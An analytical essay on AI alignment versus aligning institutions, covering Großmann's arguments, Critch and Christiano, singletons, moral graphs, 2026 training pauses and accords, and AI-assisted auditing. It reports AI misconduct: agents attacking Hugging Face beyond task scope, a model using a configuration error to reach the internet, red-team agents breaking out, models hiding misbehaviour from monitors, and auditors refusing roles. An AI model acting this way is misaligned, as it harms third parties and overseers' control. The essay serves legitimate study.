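Großmann points out that people call an AI misaligned either because it departs from what someone intended or because it does harm. Judging by harm has odd results. If an AI in 2000 had invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, people would have found it helpful. If transformers later caused a disaster, people could call that AI misaligned in hindsight, although nothing about it had changed. Courts usually judge negligence by what someone could have known at the time, and Großmann wants people to judge alignment the same way. Someone then has to decide in advance what the AI should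 aim for, even though people disagree about what they want and can't foresee every effect of getting it.

But a vague idea can still have clear cases. A car without brakes is unsafe, even though nobody has a perfect definition of a safe car. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, then carried on because its peers were doing it. We can call that misaligned without a complete theory of human values. The objection is stronger against social alignment than against direct alignment.

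Großmann bases the claim that alignment is unsolvable partly on mathematics. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Later results extended this to most interesting questions about what programs do. Großmann cites a 2026 proof by Ayushi Agarwal that the same limit applies to checking alignment in any AI system able to run arbitrary programs. Simpler neural networks can be checked in principle, but no known method is fast in every case. No finite number of tests can certify how a system will behave on an unlimited range of inputs.

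These proofs concern the worst case. They rule out a method that works for every system, but people may still be able to check the particular system they have. Programmers routinely write programs that stop. In 2009, researchers proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, met its specification, which they could do largely because they had designed the software with the proof in mind. Delivery companies plan good routes every morning, although nobody knows a fast general method for finding the best one.

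Großmann accepts that his proofs do not rule out success in restricted settings, but he thinks they are the right test when someone wants a general guarantee. That is fair, though software security is also unsolvable by that standard, and people still rely on it for online banking. Neural networks are harder to verify than seL4 because nobody designs them to be easy to check. The experiments he cites on current models are therefore more worrying than the proofs. In some, training a model against a monitor encouraged it to hide its misbehaviour, and in others, monitors became less reliable when agents knew about them. These results are evidence about ordinary cases, but only with the methods researchers have tried so far.

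He also argues that rare failures add up. Andrew Critch had calculated in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020) that being just 55% sure a million operations will all be safe requires being about 99.99994% sure of each one. This calculation treats the operations as independent, but copies of one model tend to fail together, so there might be a long safe period and then a great many failures at once. The standard is also only that high when a single failure would be a catastrophe. For a tax office, one wrong bill in a million would be an excellent record.

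The last claim, that alignment is insufficient, holds up best. Großmann argues that alignment does not compose, meaning that a group of aligned systems need not be an aligned group. Besides the teams of AI consultants that behaved less ethically than single agents, he cites an experiment in which pressure to conform pushed a whole population of agents to the opposite of the opinion each had started with. In another, changing the order in which agents interacted changed the group's decision, even though the models and instructions stayed the same. He admits that none of these studies shows that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

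The example of the ten firms fills that gap because it assumes perfect alignment. One example is enough to refute the idea that aligned parts always make an aligned whole. But neither this example nor laboratory experiments with imperfect agents can show how often real economies would fail this way.

If every AI were socially aligned, the problem would shrink but not quite disappear. Suppose ten relief agencies have AIs with the same goal of saving as many people as possible. Each sees the same flooded town on the news and sends its lorries there, while another town gets none. The AIs can fix this by talking to each other, which is much easier than getting a rival to give up £2 million.

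Harmless acts can also combine into a harmful one. In one of Großmann's examples, a small group of hackers is about to give up on a target that runs unfamiliar software. An AI explains the software, interprets some logs and adapts existing code, and together these let the hackers break in. Each request would be legitimate if it came from an engineer, so an AI that cannot tell the engineer from the hackers has to help both or refuse both.

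Some researchers would respond by aligning groups of AIs as well as individual ones. Großmann objects that the problem would come back when those groups deal with people, companies and governments. He is probably right, but human institutions have the same difficulty. Honest judges don't guarantee a just legal system, but countries still try to appoint them. Großmann does not dismiss alignment research, but he thinks waiting for a complete solution would delay work on making institutions more resilient, which is a more modest conclusion than his title suggests.

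### Research on many people and many AIs

Critch had reached a similar conclusion in 2020 and tried to work out what researchers should do about it. He observed that most alignment research deals with one person and one AI system, while the world will contain many of both. He gave each of ten research fields a score out of 10 for how much it would help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something equally bad. Teaching AI systems what people prefer, a central part of alignment research, got 1. Computational social choice, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, got 7. Research on making AI and its developers accountable got 8. He called the scores entirely subjective.

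One reason for the low scores was that progress on alignment might mainly lead companies to release powerful AI sooner. If a company releases a product as soon as it is reliable enough, better methods will bring the release forward without making the released product more reliable. *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, which condenses a longer report by Critch and David Krueger, raises the same concern that solving alignment for one person and one AI could speed the release of powerful systems into a world that is not prepared for many of them.

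In a later talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger described a "ditch of danger". A company has no reason to release a very badly aligned AI, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the AI becomes useful long before it becomes trustworthy. The company then has a strong incentive to release it, since other people bear most of the risk of a catastrophe.

Critch's positive case was that research can make AI easier to regulate, because governments find it hard to demand something that companies can plausibly call impossible. Companies can say that nobody knows how to build fair or accountable AI if it is ten years of research away, but that excuse is much weaker if it is only one year away. Critch therefore wanted computer scientists to guess what the public would demand over the next few decades and start solving those problems early.

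Paul Christiano, the researcher behind amplification, questioned both arguments in the comments on Critch's post. He thought companies weigh reliability against other qualities such as speed, so better methods should make the released product more reliable. He also asked how technical progress would help when there are many parties. He argued that a firm or a government can use an aligned AI just as a person can, and that AIs representing individuals can take part in markets and democracies. Most of the remaining work seemed to him to be on institutions, and he doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it. He also could not see why a group that got far ahead of everyone else would choose to use techniques researchers had invented for sharing power.

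Critch replied that giving everyone a more powerful agent amplifies what each person wants, which might only hasten a destructive outcome. He wanted AI systems that fit into society, meaning that outsiders could see what they were doing and whether it was fair. Otherwise people would fight over what each other's AIs were doing. Another AI researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, was not convinced that the social problem should come first. She thought it depended on how hard each problem was, and on whether aligning AI with society would become easy once researchers could align it with one user.

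The example of the ten firms suggests a partial answer to Christiano. A contract with fines works only if each firm can tell when another firm's AI has broken it, preferably without seeing that firm's business secrets. Two governments that agreed not to train AI beyond some limit would need to check each other in the same way. Checking compliance is a technical problem that arises only when there is more than one party, and perfect direct alignment would not solve it. But Christiano seems right about much of the rest, because no algorithm can make the tenth firm sign the contract.

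Aligning single systems also comes first in some cases. A commenter, Nisan, pointed out that people may need an AI that reliably does what one person wants before they can build one that helps two people write a contract within limits set by a third. Alignment good enough for an ordinary product might not be good enough for that.

### Leaving the rest to a superintelligence

Someone who owned all ten building firms would not have their problem. She would pay £10 million to earn £3 million each time, so she would tell her AI not to do it. This is a large part of the appeal of leaving the remaining alignment problems to a single aligned superintelligence, a much more ambitious idea.

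The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out an early version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He thought an AI able to improve itself might quickly become far more capable than everything around it. The future could then depend mainly on the goals of the first AI to pass some threshold. An AI with goals hostile or indifferent to people could wipe them out, while one with good goals could stop a hostile AI from arising or find some other way to keep people safe and prosperous. A small group that got the first AI right might therefore do more than a worldwide campaign to reform everything else.

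The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). He used the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, which could be an AI, a world government or a set of rules that everyone enforces. A singleton can end arms races and other traps because it has no rivals. Bostrom also thought it better to develop superintelligence before certain other dangerous technologies, such as advanced nanotechnology, because a well-designed superintelligence would help people handle them. Learning to handle those technologies first would do much less to make superintelligence safe.

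He thought the AI's designers might tell it to work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, an approach that Yudkowsky had proposed in 2004. He did not expect the designers to write down everything that people value. They would not need to know the best voting system or the right level of tax, as long as they built an AI that could find out.

This is a strong argument if its assumptions hold. Designing institutions is intellectual work, so an AI much better than people at nearly all intellectual work should be better at that too. The argument would also address part of Großmann's last claim, because separate AIs cannot compete destructively if only one of them matters.

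But the argument needs one system to pull far ahead of the others. If progress is gradual, or rivals copy each advance within months, several superintelligences will arrive at about the same time. They would face the ten firms' problem with much more at stake. They might be extremely good at making agreements, which Bostrom allowed could lead to a singleton, but also at making threats. In her exchange with Christiano under Critch's post, Kosoy feared that if many parties could build powerful AI, the companies and governments with the most capital would use it to gain power until everyone else became irrelevant.

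A superintelligence would also need the right target. If it simply obeyed its owner, it would solve only the owner's problems. To solve everybody's, it would need a target that people agreed on, and they might still disagree after thinking for longer. The designers would have to decide what counts as thinking better, and a priest and a biologist might give different answers.

Legitimate authority is harder to supply by design. Nobody has voted to let an AI company or its government settle the world's disputes. Critch described using aligned AI to govern other powerful technologies as essentially a plan to take over the world in the name of making it safer, and did not want to encourage lots of people to try. Christiano also opposed takeovers, but replied that an aligned AI could help people negotiate without taking over anything. His version is much easier to accept, but it leaves the decisions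 with the parties, who may still not agree.

A government that expected a rival to build superintelligence first could have good reason to sabotage the project, or even start a war, before finding out how benevolent the superintelligence was. Bostrom hoped to reduce this danger by having developers commit early to using superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity. This commitment would be more credible if outsiders could check that developers were keeping it.

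Finally, the people in charge need time to reflect. They could have the AI prevent immediate disasters, ask it to explain the options, and spend decades arguing before they did anything permanent. But a group that feared losing its lead, or its next election, might prefer to decide quickly.

### Good people with bad instructions

Even well-meaning people might direct a superintelligence badly. In 1900, New Zealand was the only self-governing country where women could vote in national elections, and much of the world lived under colonial rule. Decent statesmen from that year might have asked a superintelligence to end disease and war, and then to create a world order that kept everyone in what the statesmen considered their proper place, and it could have made that order last. Today's leaders presumably have blind spots too, and by definition they are unaware of them.

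Even well-meant instructions could cause a great loss. A government might ask AI for long life, comfort and safety for everyone, then make the arrangement permanent so that nobody could take it away. Almost anyone alive today would find the result wonderful. Wiser people might think it closed off possibilities worth far more, much as a comfortable childhood would be a poor substitute for a whole life. How bad this would be depends on how much someone values the distant future, and a person whose parents are dying would probably accept the arrangement.

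Supporters of the argument can reply that the superintelligence would warn people about such mistakes. A directly aligned one would warn them if they asked, but they might not ask, or might not like the answer. Its developers could build it to refuse permanent changes until people had thought about them for long enough. But the developers would then decide how long is enough, and who could overrule the AI in an emergency. Much of the problem of aligning institutions would therefore remain in the one that controlled the superintelligence.

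In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagined a world in which developers had avoided the worst dangers and AI was as useful as a country full of geniuses. He thought it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. But he saw no strong reason why AI would favour democracy and peace by itself. In a conflict, unlike in the fight against a disease, both sides can use AI, and some of its uses, such as surveillance and propaganda, seemed especially helpful to dictators.

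Amodei therefore wanted people to work for a good outcome. He proposed that a coalition of democracies should secure its supply of computer chips, slow its rivals' access to them and use AI to gain a military advantage. It would then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. He also hoped that AI could make courts more impartial and help people claim public services they were entitled to.

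Like Bostrom's singleton, the coalition would need a large lead, and its members would have to use it well. Its governments would have to stay democratic while holding more power over other countries, and perhaps over their own citizens, than any democracy has had. Anthropic would probably gain if democracies quickly bought a lot of AI, which is a reason to examine the proposal carefully but does not make it wrong. The bigger difficulty is that rival governments might see the coalition as a threat and speed up their own programmes, leaving everyone less time to check whether their AI was aligned.

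## Whether institutions must be aligned first or at the same time

Amodei's coalition would give enormous power to governments as they are now. If aligned AI does good only where institutions already work, aligning AI and hoping that institutions catch up may be a mistake. Some people would reform institutions first, and others would work on both at once. Those who would start with AI reply that AI development will not pause while institutions are reformed.

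### Building on people

The simplest argument for aligning institutions first is that their members already have human values, which gives institutions a head start over AI. Some people who hold this view would not allow AI to become generally intelligent. They would try to build a superintelligence out of people, using narrow AI to help them work together. It would begin as a very well-designed organisation and might later connect its members' brains.

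Even then, the members' good values would not guarantee a good organisation. The plan also works only if nobody builds general AI while the organisation is growing. Stopping everyone from building it would take a worldwide authority that was strong, trusted and hard to corrupt, which is roughly what the plan is supposed to produce.

### An economy aimed at growth

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) give a different reason for aligning institutions first. They argue that the economy must be aligned with human values before AI can be. If companies develop AI in an economy whose goal is endless growth, they will in effect train it to pursue growth, and a superintelligent AI might then treat people as resources for its own expansion. They also doubt that clever AI would repair institutions afterwards. They point out that countries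 already know how to stop climate change, but vested interests and misinformation obstruct them.

They propose an economy that satisfices, meaning that it meets several basic needs at once without pushing any single goal to the extreme. They use the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut" as a guide. This is a diagram with a minimum level of things like health and education on the inside and environmental limits on the outside. Governments would cap the resources that AI uses. The leading AI companies would become non-profits under collective ownership, or countries would take over AI development, perhaps through a shared laboratory like CERN, the European physics centre.

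The argument is weakest on how the economy's goal gets into the AI. Developers train models to score well on human ratings and tests, not to raise GDP. The wish for profit affects which scores they choose and how much they spend on checking. That influence can do plenty of harm, as with software that maximises engagement, but it differs from giving an AI the goal of growth.

Satisficing does not fully solve the problem either, because an AI with a modest target could keep gathering resources to become more certain that it had reached the target, as Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence*. The Doughnut's outer limits would prevent this if the AI stayed within them, but getting an AI to stay within limits is the original alignment problem.

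Removing the profit motive also doesn't remove competition. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons, though neither did so for profit. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and set up a for-profit arm four years later because it needed more money than donors would give. O'Neill and colleagues may be right that a less competitive economy would make AI safer, but a country or company that adopted their ideas on its own could fall behind.

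### The case for starting with AI

People have been trying for centuries to make governments honest and companies considerate. O'Neill and colleagues themselves quote the economist Thorstein Veblen's observation, more than a hundred years old, that technology changes faster than institutions. They also report that in April 2026 the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was 2032. If that forecast is about right, their plan would require replacing the world's economic system in about six years.

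A developer can retrain a model in months. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) argues that this makes model behaviour a good place to intervene, because models are improving much faster than laws and the gap will probably widen. The paper presents this work as an addition to regulation, not a substitute for it. A stronger version of the argument adds that people have survived bad institutions many times but might not recover from a badly misaligned superintelligence. On this view, a society with ten years to work on these problems should use them to align AI.

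This does not settle the matter, because researchers cannot finish AI alignment by themselves. They work for companies, which decide how much time and computing power alignment gets and whether to wait for the results. Klingefjord and colleagues also point out that a model faithful to one political party might, under competitive pressure, produce propaganda so persuasive that it damages public debate. For a model to serve people besides its operator, somebody has to want that and pay for the work.

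### Full-stack alignment

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes aligning AI systems and institutions at the same time. It describes society as a stack, with people at the bottom, AI systems and companies above them, and markets and governments at the top. Information about what people value gets lost on the way up. For example, someone joins a social network to feel close to her friends, but the recommendation system records this as clicks, the company counts daily users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's announcement of the project, gives a similar example in which a parent's wish for a well-rounded child turns into test scores and school rankings.

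Repairing only one layer may not be enough. If engineers taught the recommendation system to recognise real friendship, a company that cared only about daily users could tell them to change it back. If the directors changed the company's goal instead, they would still need software that could measure something better than clicks. Edelman and colleagues therefore want every layer to use the same, richer description of what people value, and they think the two usual descriptions leave out too much.

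Economists generally use preferences, which are rankings of a person's options, often inferred from her choices. A ranking does not separate values from everything else that affects a choice. A woman who puts her career before her family produces the same ranking whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure. Economists can exclude some choices, such as those made under addiction, but they need some outside judgement to decide which ones to exclude. A ranking also omits reasons. If we look only at rankings, two groups who disagree about free speech appear to have different tastes, as if one liked tea and the other coffee, and to have nothing to discuss.

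AI developers increasingly use written principles, such as "be helpful". Suppose a student asks an AI for the answers to a take-home exam. The AI could give him the answers, refuse so that he learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers, and "be helpful" supports all three. If the developer adds "but be safe" after an accident, the AI may start refusing all medical questions. Asking the public to write the principles does not necessarily help, as one such exercise produced the instruction that the AI should be fun.

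Edelman and colleagues want "thick" models of value, which restrict what can count as a value without deciding which values are right. They compare this to grammar, which restricts what counts as a sentence but not what people talk about. A model might accept only things that people consider part of living well, which would exclude wealth sought as a means to something else. It might require a norm to come from a practice that some community follows, or a value to look good from many people's points of view. It might also test whether a new value improves on an old one. For instance, when honesty conflicts with tact, respect for the listener may explain when each should come first.

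### The moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues built and tested a model of this kind, called a moral graph. A chatbot interviews people about a difficult case, such as how an AI should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing an answer, and leaves out anything that matters only as a means to something else. The chatbot writes what remains on a card as a value, defined as a set of things people often pay attention to together when making the same kind of choice. Some people who began by citing the Bible ended with cards about whether the girl could talk to mentors with more life experience.

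Participants then compare pairs of cards. In a given situation, value A is wiser than value B if someone who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B, because A captures what was important about B or balances it with other things that matter. Each judgement that A is wiser than B adds an arrow from B to A for that situation. An algorithm can follow the arrows to the values the group considers wisest, which may not be the most popular.

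Klingefjord and colleagues tested this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three questions chosen to be divisive. Afterwards, 89.1% felt that the process had represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value had not won. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked at the top, although nobody had named them as experts. These results are impressive for such a divisive subject, but the participants had little to lose. People might judge the graph more harshly if a court or tax office used it to decide how to treat them.

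The restrictions are also less neutral than grammar. A devout participant may think that obeying scripture is the value and that the card about mentors weakens it. A card is also still text that an AI has to interpret, though it is much more specific than "be helpful". Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph to later work, so their trial shows that people can agree on such a target but not that an AI would follow it. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models in general as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

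### A gym that earns more when its members get fitter

One of their proposals for institutions is a new kind of AI-enabled market intermediary that buys services for a large group of consumers. It would find out what these consumers value and pay suppliers according to how much each contributed to that. A fitness company, for example, would earn money for contributing to its members' lasting vitality instead of from membership fees.

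Suppose a gym charges £40 a month. A member who never comes costs it £5, and a member it helps to get fitter costs it £20 in trainers' time. The gym makes £35 from the absent member and £20 from the one it helps, so it profits most from selling memberships to people who stay at home. An intermediary that represents a thousand members could offer the gym £10 a month for each member, plus £30 for each one who benefits. The gym would then make £5 from an absent member and £20 from one it had helped.

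But the intermediary has to measure the benefit, and any measure is a proxy. Suppose the gym can spend £3 coaching an absent member to give glowing answers in the intermediary's interview. If nobody notices, the gym makes 40 − 5 − 3 = £32. If the intermediary catches the trick with probability *p* and withholds the £30, the gym makes 32 − 30*p* on average. The contract works if this is less than the £20 the gym would make honestly, which requires *p* to be above 0.4. That detection rate may be feasible for fitness but much harder to reach for something like meaningful work.

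The gym could also recruit people who were already fit. Britain had this problem when it began paying private firms in 2011 to get unemployed people into lasting work, with most of the payment depending on results. Evaluators found that firms tended to concentrate on the people easiest to place. The intermediary would have to estimate how each member would have done without the gym, and somebody would have to check that the gym had not bribed the intermediary. Edelman and colleagues list how to make measurements hard to manipulate among the open research questions, and they report no trial of such a contract.

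They would like to pay AI companies in the same way, by how much an assistant improves its users' lives. Here the two kinds of alignment depend on each other, because the intermediary needs an AI it can trust to interview people and judge the results, and AI companies have more reason to build one if intermediaries will pay for it. This is a reason to work on both at once, but it leaves open how to start. Gyms might be a better place to begin than AI companies, because a mistake there would do little harm.

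### A promise to pause

If competition controls what AI developers do, we would expect them to drop safety measures whenever those measures become expensive. The events of 2026 partly test this prediction.

In February, Anthropic dropped its years-old commitment to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In the new policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The building firms face the same problem, since the firm that holds back alone does worst. A company gives up little by promising to pause while the danger is distant, so Anthropic's promise was weak evidence of what it would do later.

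In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thanked Anthropic for admitting the policy change in advance, but he considered it a broken promise that others had relied on and thought it would make future agreements harder. He also credited the old policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones, an idea that California and New York later included in state laws. So a voluntary promise can change institutions even if the company that made it breaks it.

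In June Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause AI development that all the leading developers would join and others could verify. It conceded that if it paused alone, it would mostly hand the lead to somebody else (The Next Web, *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*). At about the same time, OpenAI argued that no single laboratory should decide the pace and that democratic governments must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Both companies were in effect asking for an institution that did not exist. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's call was genuine (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

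### Pauses after accidents, and one without

OpenAI did stop some work after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, on the latest models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes significant costs and delays to research, and new monitoring that increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by about 20%.

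In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them break out and reach the internet. After repairs, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

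These pauses show that competition does not always keep a company from slowing down. But a company that cared only about money might also have paused, because OpenAI's agents had broken into another firm's computers, and more break-ins could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and new laws. The pauses are therefore better evidence that accidents are expensive than that OpenAI would stop for a danger that had not yet embarrassed it. They were also short, and OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to resume. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production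 safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

On 30 November, Anthropic decided to delay its next model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company had put back training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and might extend the delay in January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. The company was also moving more than 100 people who build its models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, instead described the delay as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The difference matters because a company that delays only a release can still use the model internally, including to build the next one.

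Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time that month. Critics might have expected the new shareholders to object to the delay, but the price rose by about 7% when the market opened. The rise shows that a short delay need not frighten investors, but it does not show that they reward caution. Rumours had spread that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption, which the company had not confirmed, and some buyers may have taken the delay as a sign that the next model was very powerful. The delay was also only six weeks, which is a short time for a company.

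Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents such steps as part of a "race to the top". A safety-minded company adopts a good practice, recruits people who like it, and asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it, which then take an interest too. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. He still rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable, but wants a law limiting how fast AI can improve itself. Nolan reports that Amodei would have every developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to build the next one, and that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait by itself.

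The building firms' problem would explain that gap, since a delay hurts a company less if its rivals have to accept it too. But the gap could also arise because a company risks little by asking for a law it thinks is unlikely to pass. An observer cannot tell which explanation is right until a legislature offers to pass such a law. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and they wanted a ban on AI that improves itself, not a waiting period.

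### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the arrangement. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

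The accord also does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Each company can hire its own auditor, which gives an auditor that wants to be hired again a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks similarly paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed.

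CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. The companies are to have an internal team and an outside auditor by the end of December. By the end of January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their controls and will "aim" to have the board committees review compliance. These deadlines make the accord easier to check, since anyone can see whether a company has named an auditor, but they do not determine what happens to a company whose auditor finds something wrong.

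Companies in an ordinary competitive market delayed training, moved staff and paid for monitoring, which counts against the view that nobody can make progress on AI until the economy changes. But in every case the company chose how long to wait, and the one promise meant to bind a developer in advance did not last until it was needed. The institutions that most need to improve alongside AI are therefore the companies that train the most capable models, and the auditors, courts and regulators that could make them keep their promises. Reforming these institutions is still hard, but passing a law that lets an independent auditor stop a training run would take much less time than replacing an economic system based on growth.

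## How AI is used to align AI today, and how well it works

An auditor who could stop a training run would still have to find out whether the model was safe, and AI systems already do much of that work. Developers use AI to grade a model's answers during training, to point out flaws to human judges, to test models before release and, most recently, to invent new training methods. They leave more of the judgement to AI with each of these jobs. Developers who write the principles for an AI grader still decide what counts as good behaviour, but they may see only the finished method and its score when AI agents design a training method.

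### Grading answers against written principles

Training on human feedback requires people to compare many answers, which is slow and expensive. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic handed part of this job to AI with a method called constitutional AI. AI judged which answers were less harmful, while people still compared answers for helpfulness. The researchers first wrote a short list of principles about avoiding harm. The model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer against a principle and rewrote it, and the researchers trained the model on the rewritten answers. The model then wrote pairs of answers, an AI judge picked the one in each pair that fitted a principle better, and the researchers trained a reward model on these choices.

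Anthropic has since replaced the short list with a long constitution that explains the reasons behind its rules, and its models use it to write practice conversations as well as to rank answers. By the end of 2024, OpenAI was training models to reason through its written safety policies before answering, and using another model to grade them against the same policies. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) classes AI feedback as direct alignment work, which is engineering that makes a particular system more aligned, rather than research into how to do so.

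Suppose one of the AI judge's principles is to prefer the more honest answer. A user asks whether his plan for a restaurant will work. One answer praises the plan, and another points out that he forgot to budget for rent. The judge picks the second, and training makes such answers more likely. But the judge may also mistake hedging for honesty. If it does, it will make that mistake in every comparison, and the trained model will learn to hedge about everything. Human graders also make mistakes, but different graders make different ones, which partly cancel out. Developers can look for the judge's mistakes by checking a sample of its choices, as long as they can tell for themselves which answer is better.

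### Criticism for a human judge

When people can't easily tell which answer is better, an AI can help by criticising the answers. For example, one AI writes a program and another lists possible faults in it. A person checks these objections and decides whether to accept the program, and developers can use that decision as training feedback. Researchers call this kind of help scalable oversight because it should let people judge work they could not judge unaided.

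In 2024, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. Much stronger models have since replaced the one CriticGPT was built on. The criticism now often goes to another AI, which revises its work before any person sees it.

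The person makes the final decision, but the critic largely determines what she looks at. If it lists thirty objections and only three matter, she still has most of the work to do. If she knows much less than the critic, she may not be able to tell a real flaw from a plausible but made-up one, and training a critic to persuade her could make this worse.

### Auditing other models

Auditing gives AI more of the work, because the AI decides how to test a model as well as what to say about the results. In 2022, DeepMind researchers had one language model write questions that might provoke offensive answers from another, and used a third program to detect them. Since then, agents that hold whole conversations have largely replaced single questions. *ANCHOR* (2026), which proposes its own auditing system, traces this line of work to agents that looked for deception and hidden goals in Claude Opus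 4 before its release in 2025.

Petri, an open-source tool from that year, is now commonly used. A researcher briefly describes the behaviour to look for, such as helping with a harmful request when the user disguises it as role-play. An auditor model invents a scenario, plays the user and fakes the replies of any software the target model tries to use. After several turns, a judge model scores the target's worst behaviour, for example on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 10 (detailed harmful help). People can then read the worst conversations and decide whether to retrain the model.

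To test AI auditors, researchers need models whose faults they already know. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and an investigator agent that tries to identify the behaviour. The agent did best with tools that helped it question a model from outside. This is a little disappointing, because looking inside a model is one of the main advantages AI developers have over people who investigate institutions. The agent's success also varied a great deal with how the researchers had trained the model. Tools that produced accurate guesses about the hidden behaviour did not always help, because the agent did not always use them well.

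An auditor can also miss a fault because of its own good behaviour. *ANCHOR* tests whether AI agents will help people who want to cause a catastrophe, so the auditor has to play such a person convincingly. According to *ANCHOR*, existing auditors either refuse the role or fail to get the target to do harmful work, which makes the target look safer than it is.

The biggest known failure of auditing happened in practice. After cybersecurity incidents involving its own models in 2026, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release auditing had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. OpenAI's agents were in a similar position when they attacked Hugging Face. The new test should detect a repeat of the problem, but nobody thought to include it until after the incidents.

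### Teaching a strong model with a weak teacher

Auditing finds faults, but people still have to fix them. In 2026, researchers began to report AI agents that also look for fixes. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that, with very little human help, retrains a model to reduce failures such as flattery and political bias. A month later, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the more open problem of how to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one.

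OpenAI researchers introduced this problem in 2023 as a small-scale version of people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. A small model stands in for the people. It labels examples, some of them wrongly, and a larger model learns from the labels. If the larger model copies the mistakes, it does no better than the small one. The researchers want it to do better by using what it has already learned.

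They measure success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The "best possible score" is what the strong model achieves after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model reaches 80% with correct labels. If it reaches 70% with the teacher's labels, the PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than the teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels.

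Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the task of predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred. One method trained the strong model to write criticisms that would help the weak one judge. The researchers' best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, each with its own computer and a vague direction to start from. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum, and a separate program scored their results. They reached a PGR of 0.97. In the example above, the student would be right 64.6% of the time with the researchers' best method and 79.4% with Claude's.

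One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.93, used consistency. If a model prefers answer A to answer B, it should still prefer A when B comes first. The agent rewarded the strong model for confident choices that stayed the same when the order was swapped, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. It also gave more weight to the teacher's labels where they agreed with a pattern inside the strong model.

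The comparison with the researchers was uneven. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, while two people working eight hours a day for seven days would work 112. The agents were also free to invent new methods, while the researchers were tuning old ones. But the agents were cheap. Anthropic puts their cost at about $18,000, or $22 for each hour an agent worked.

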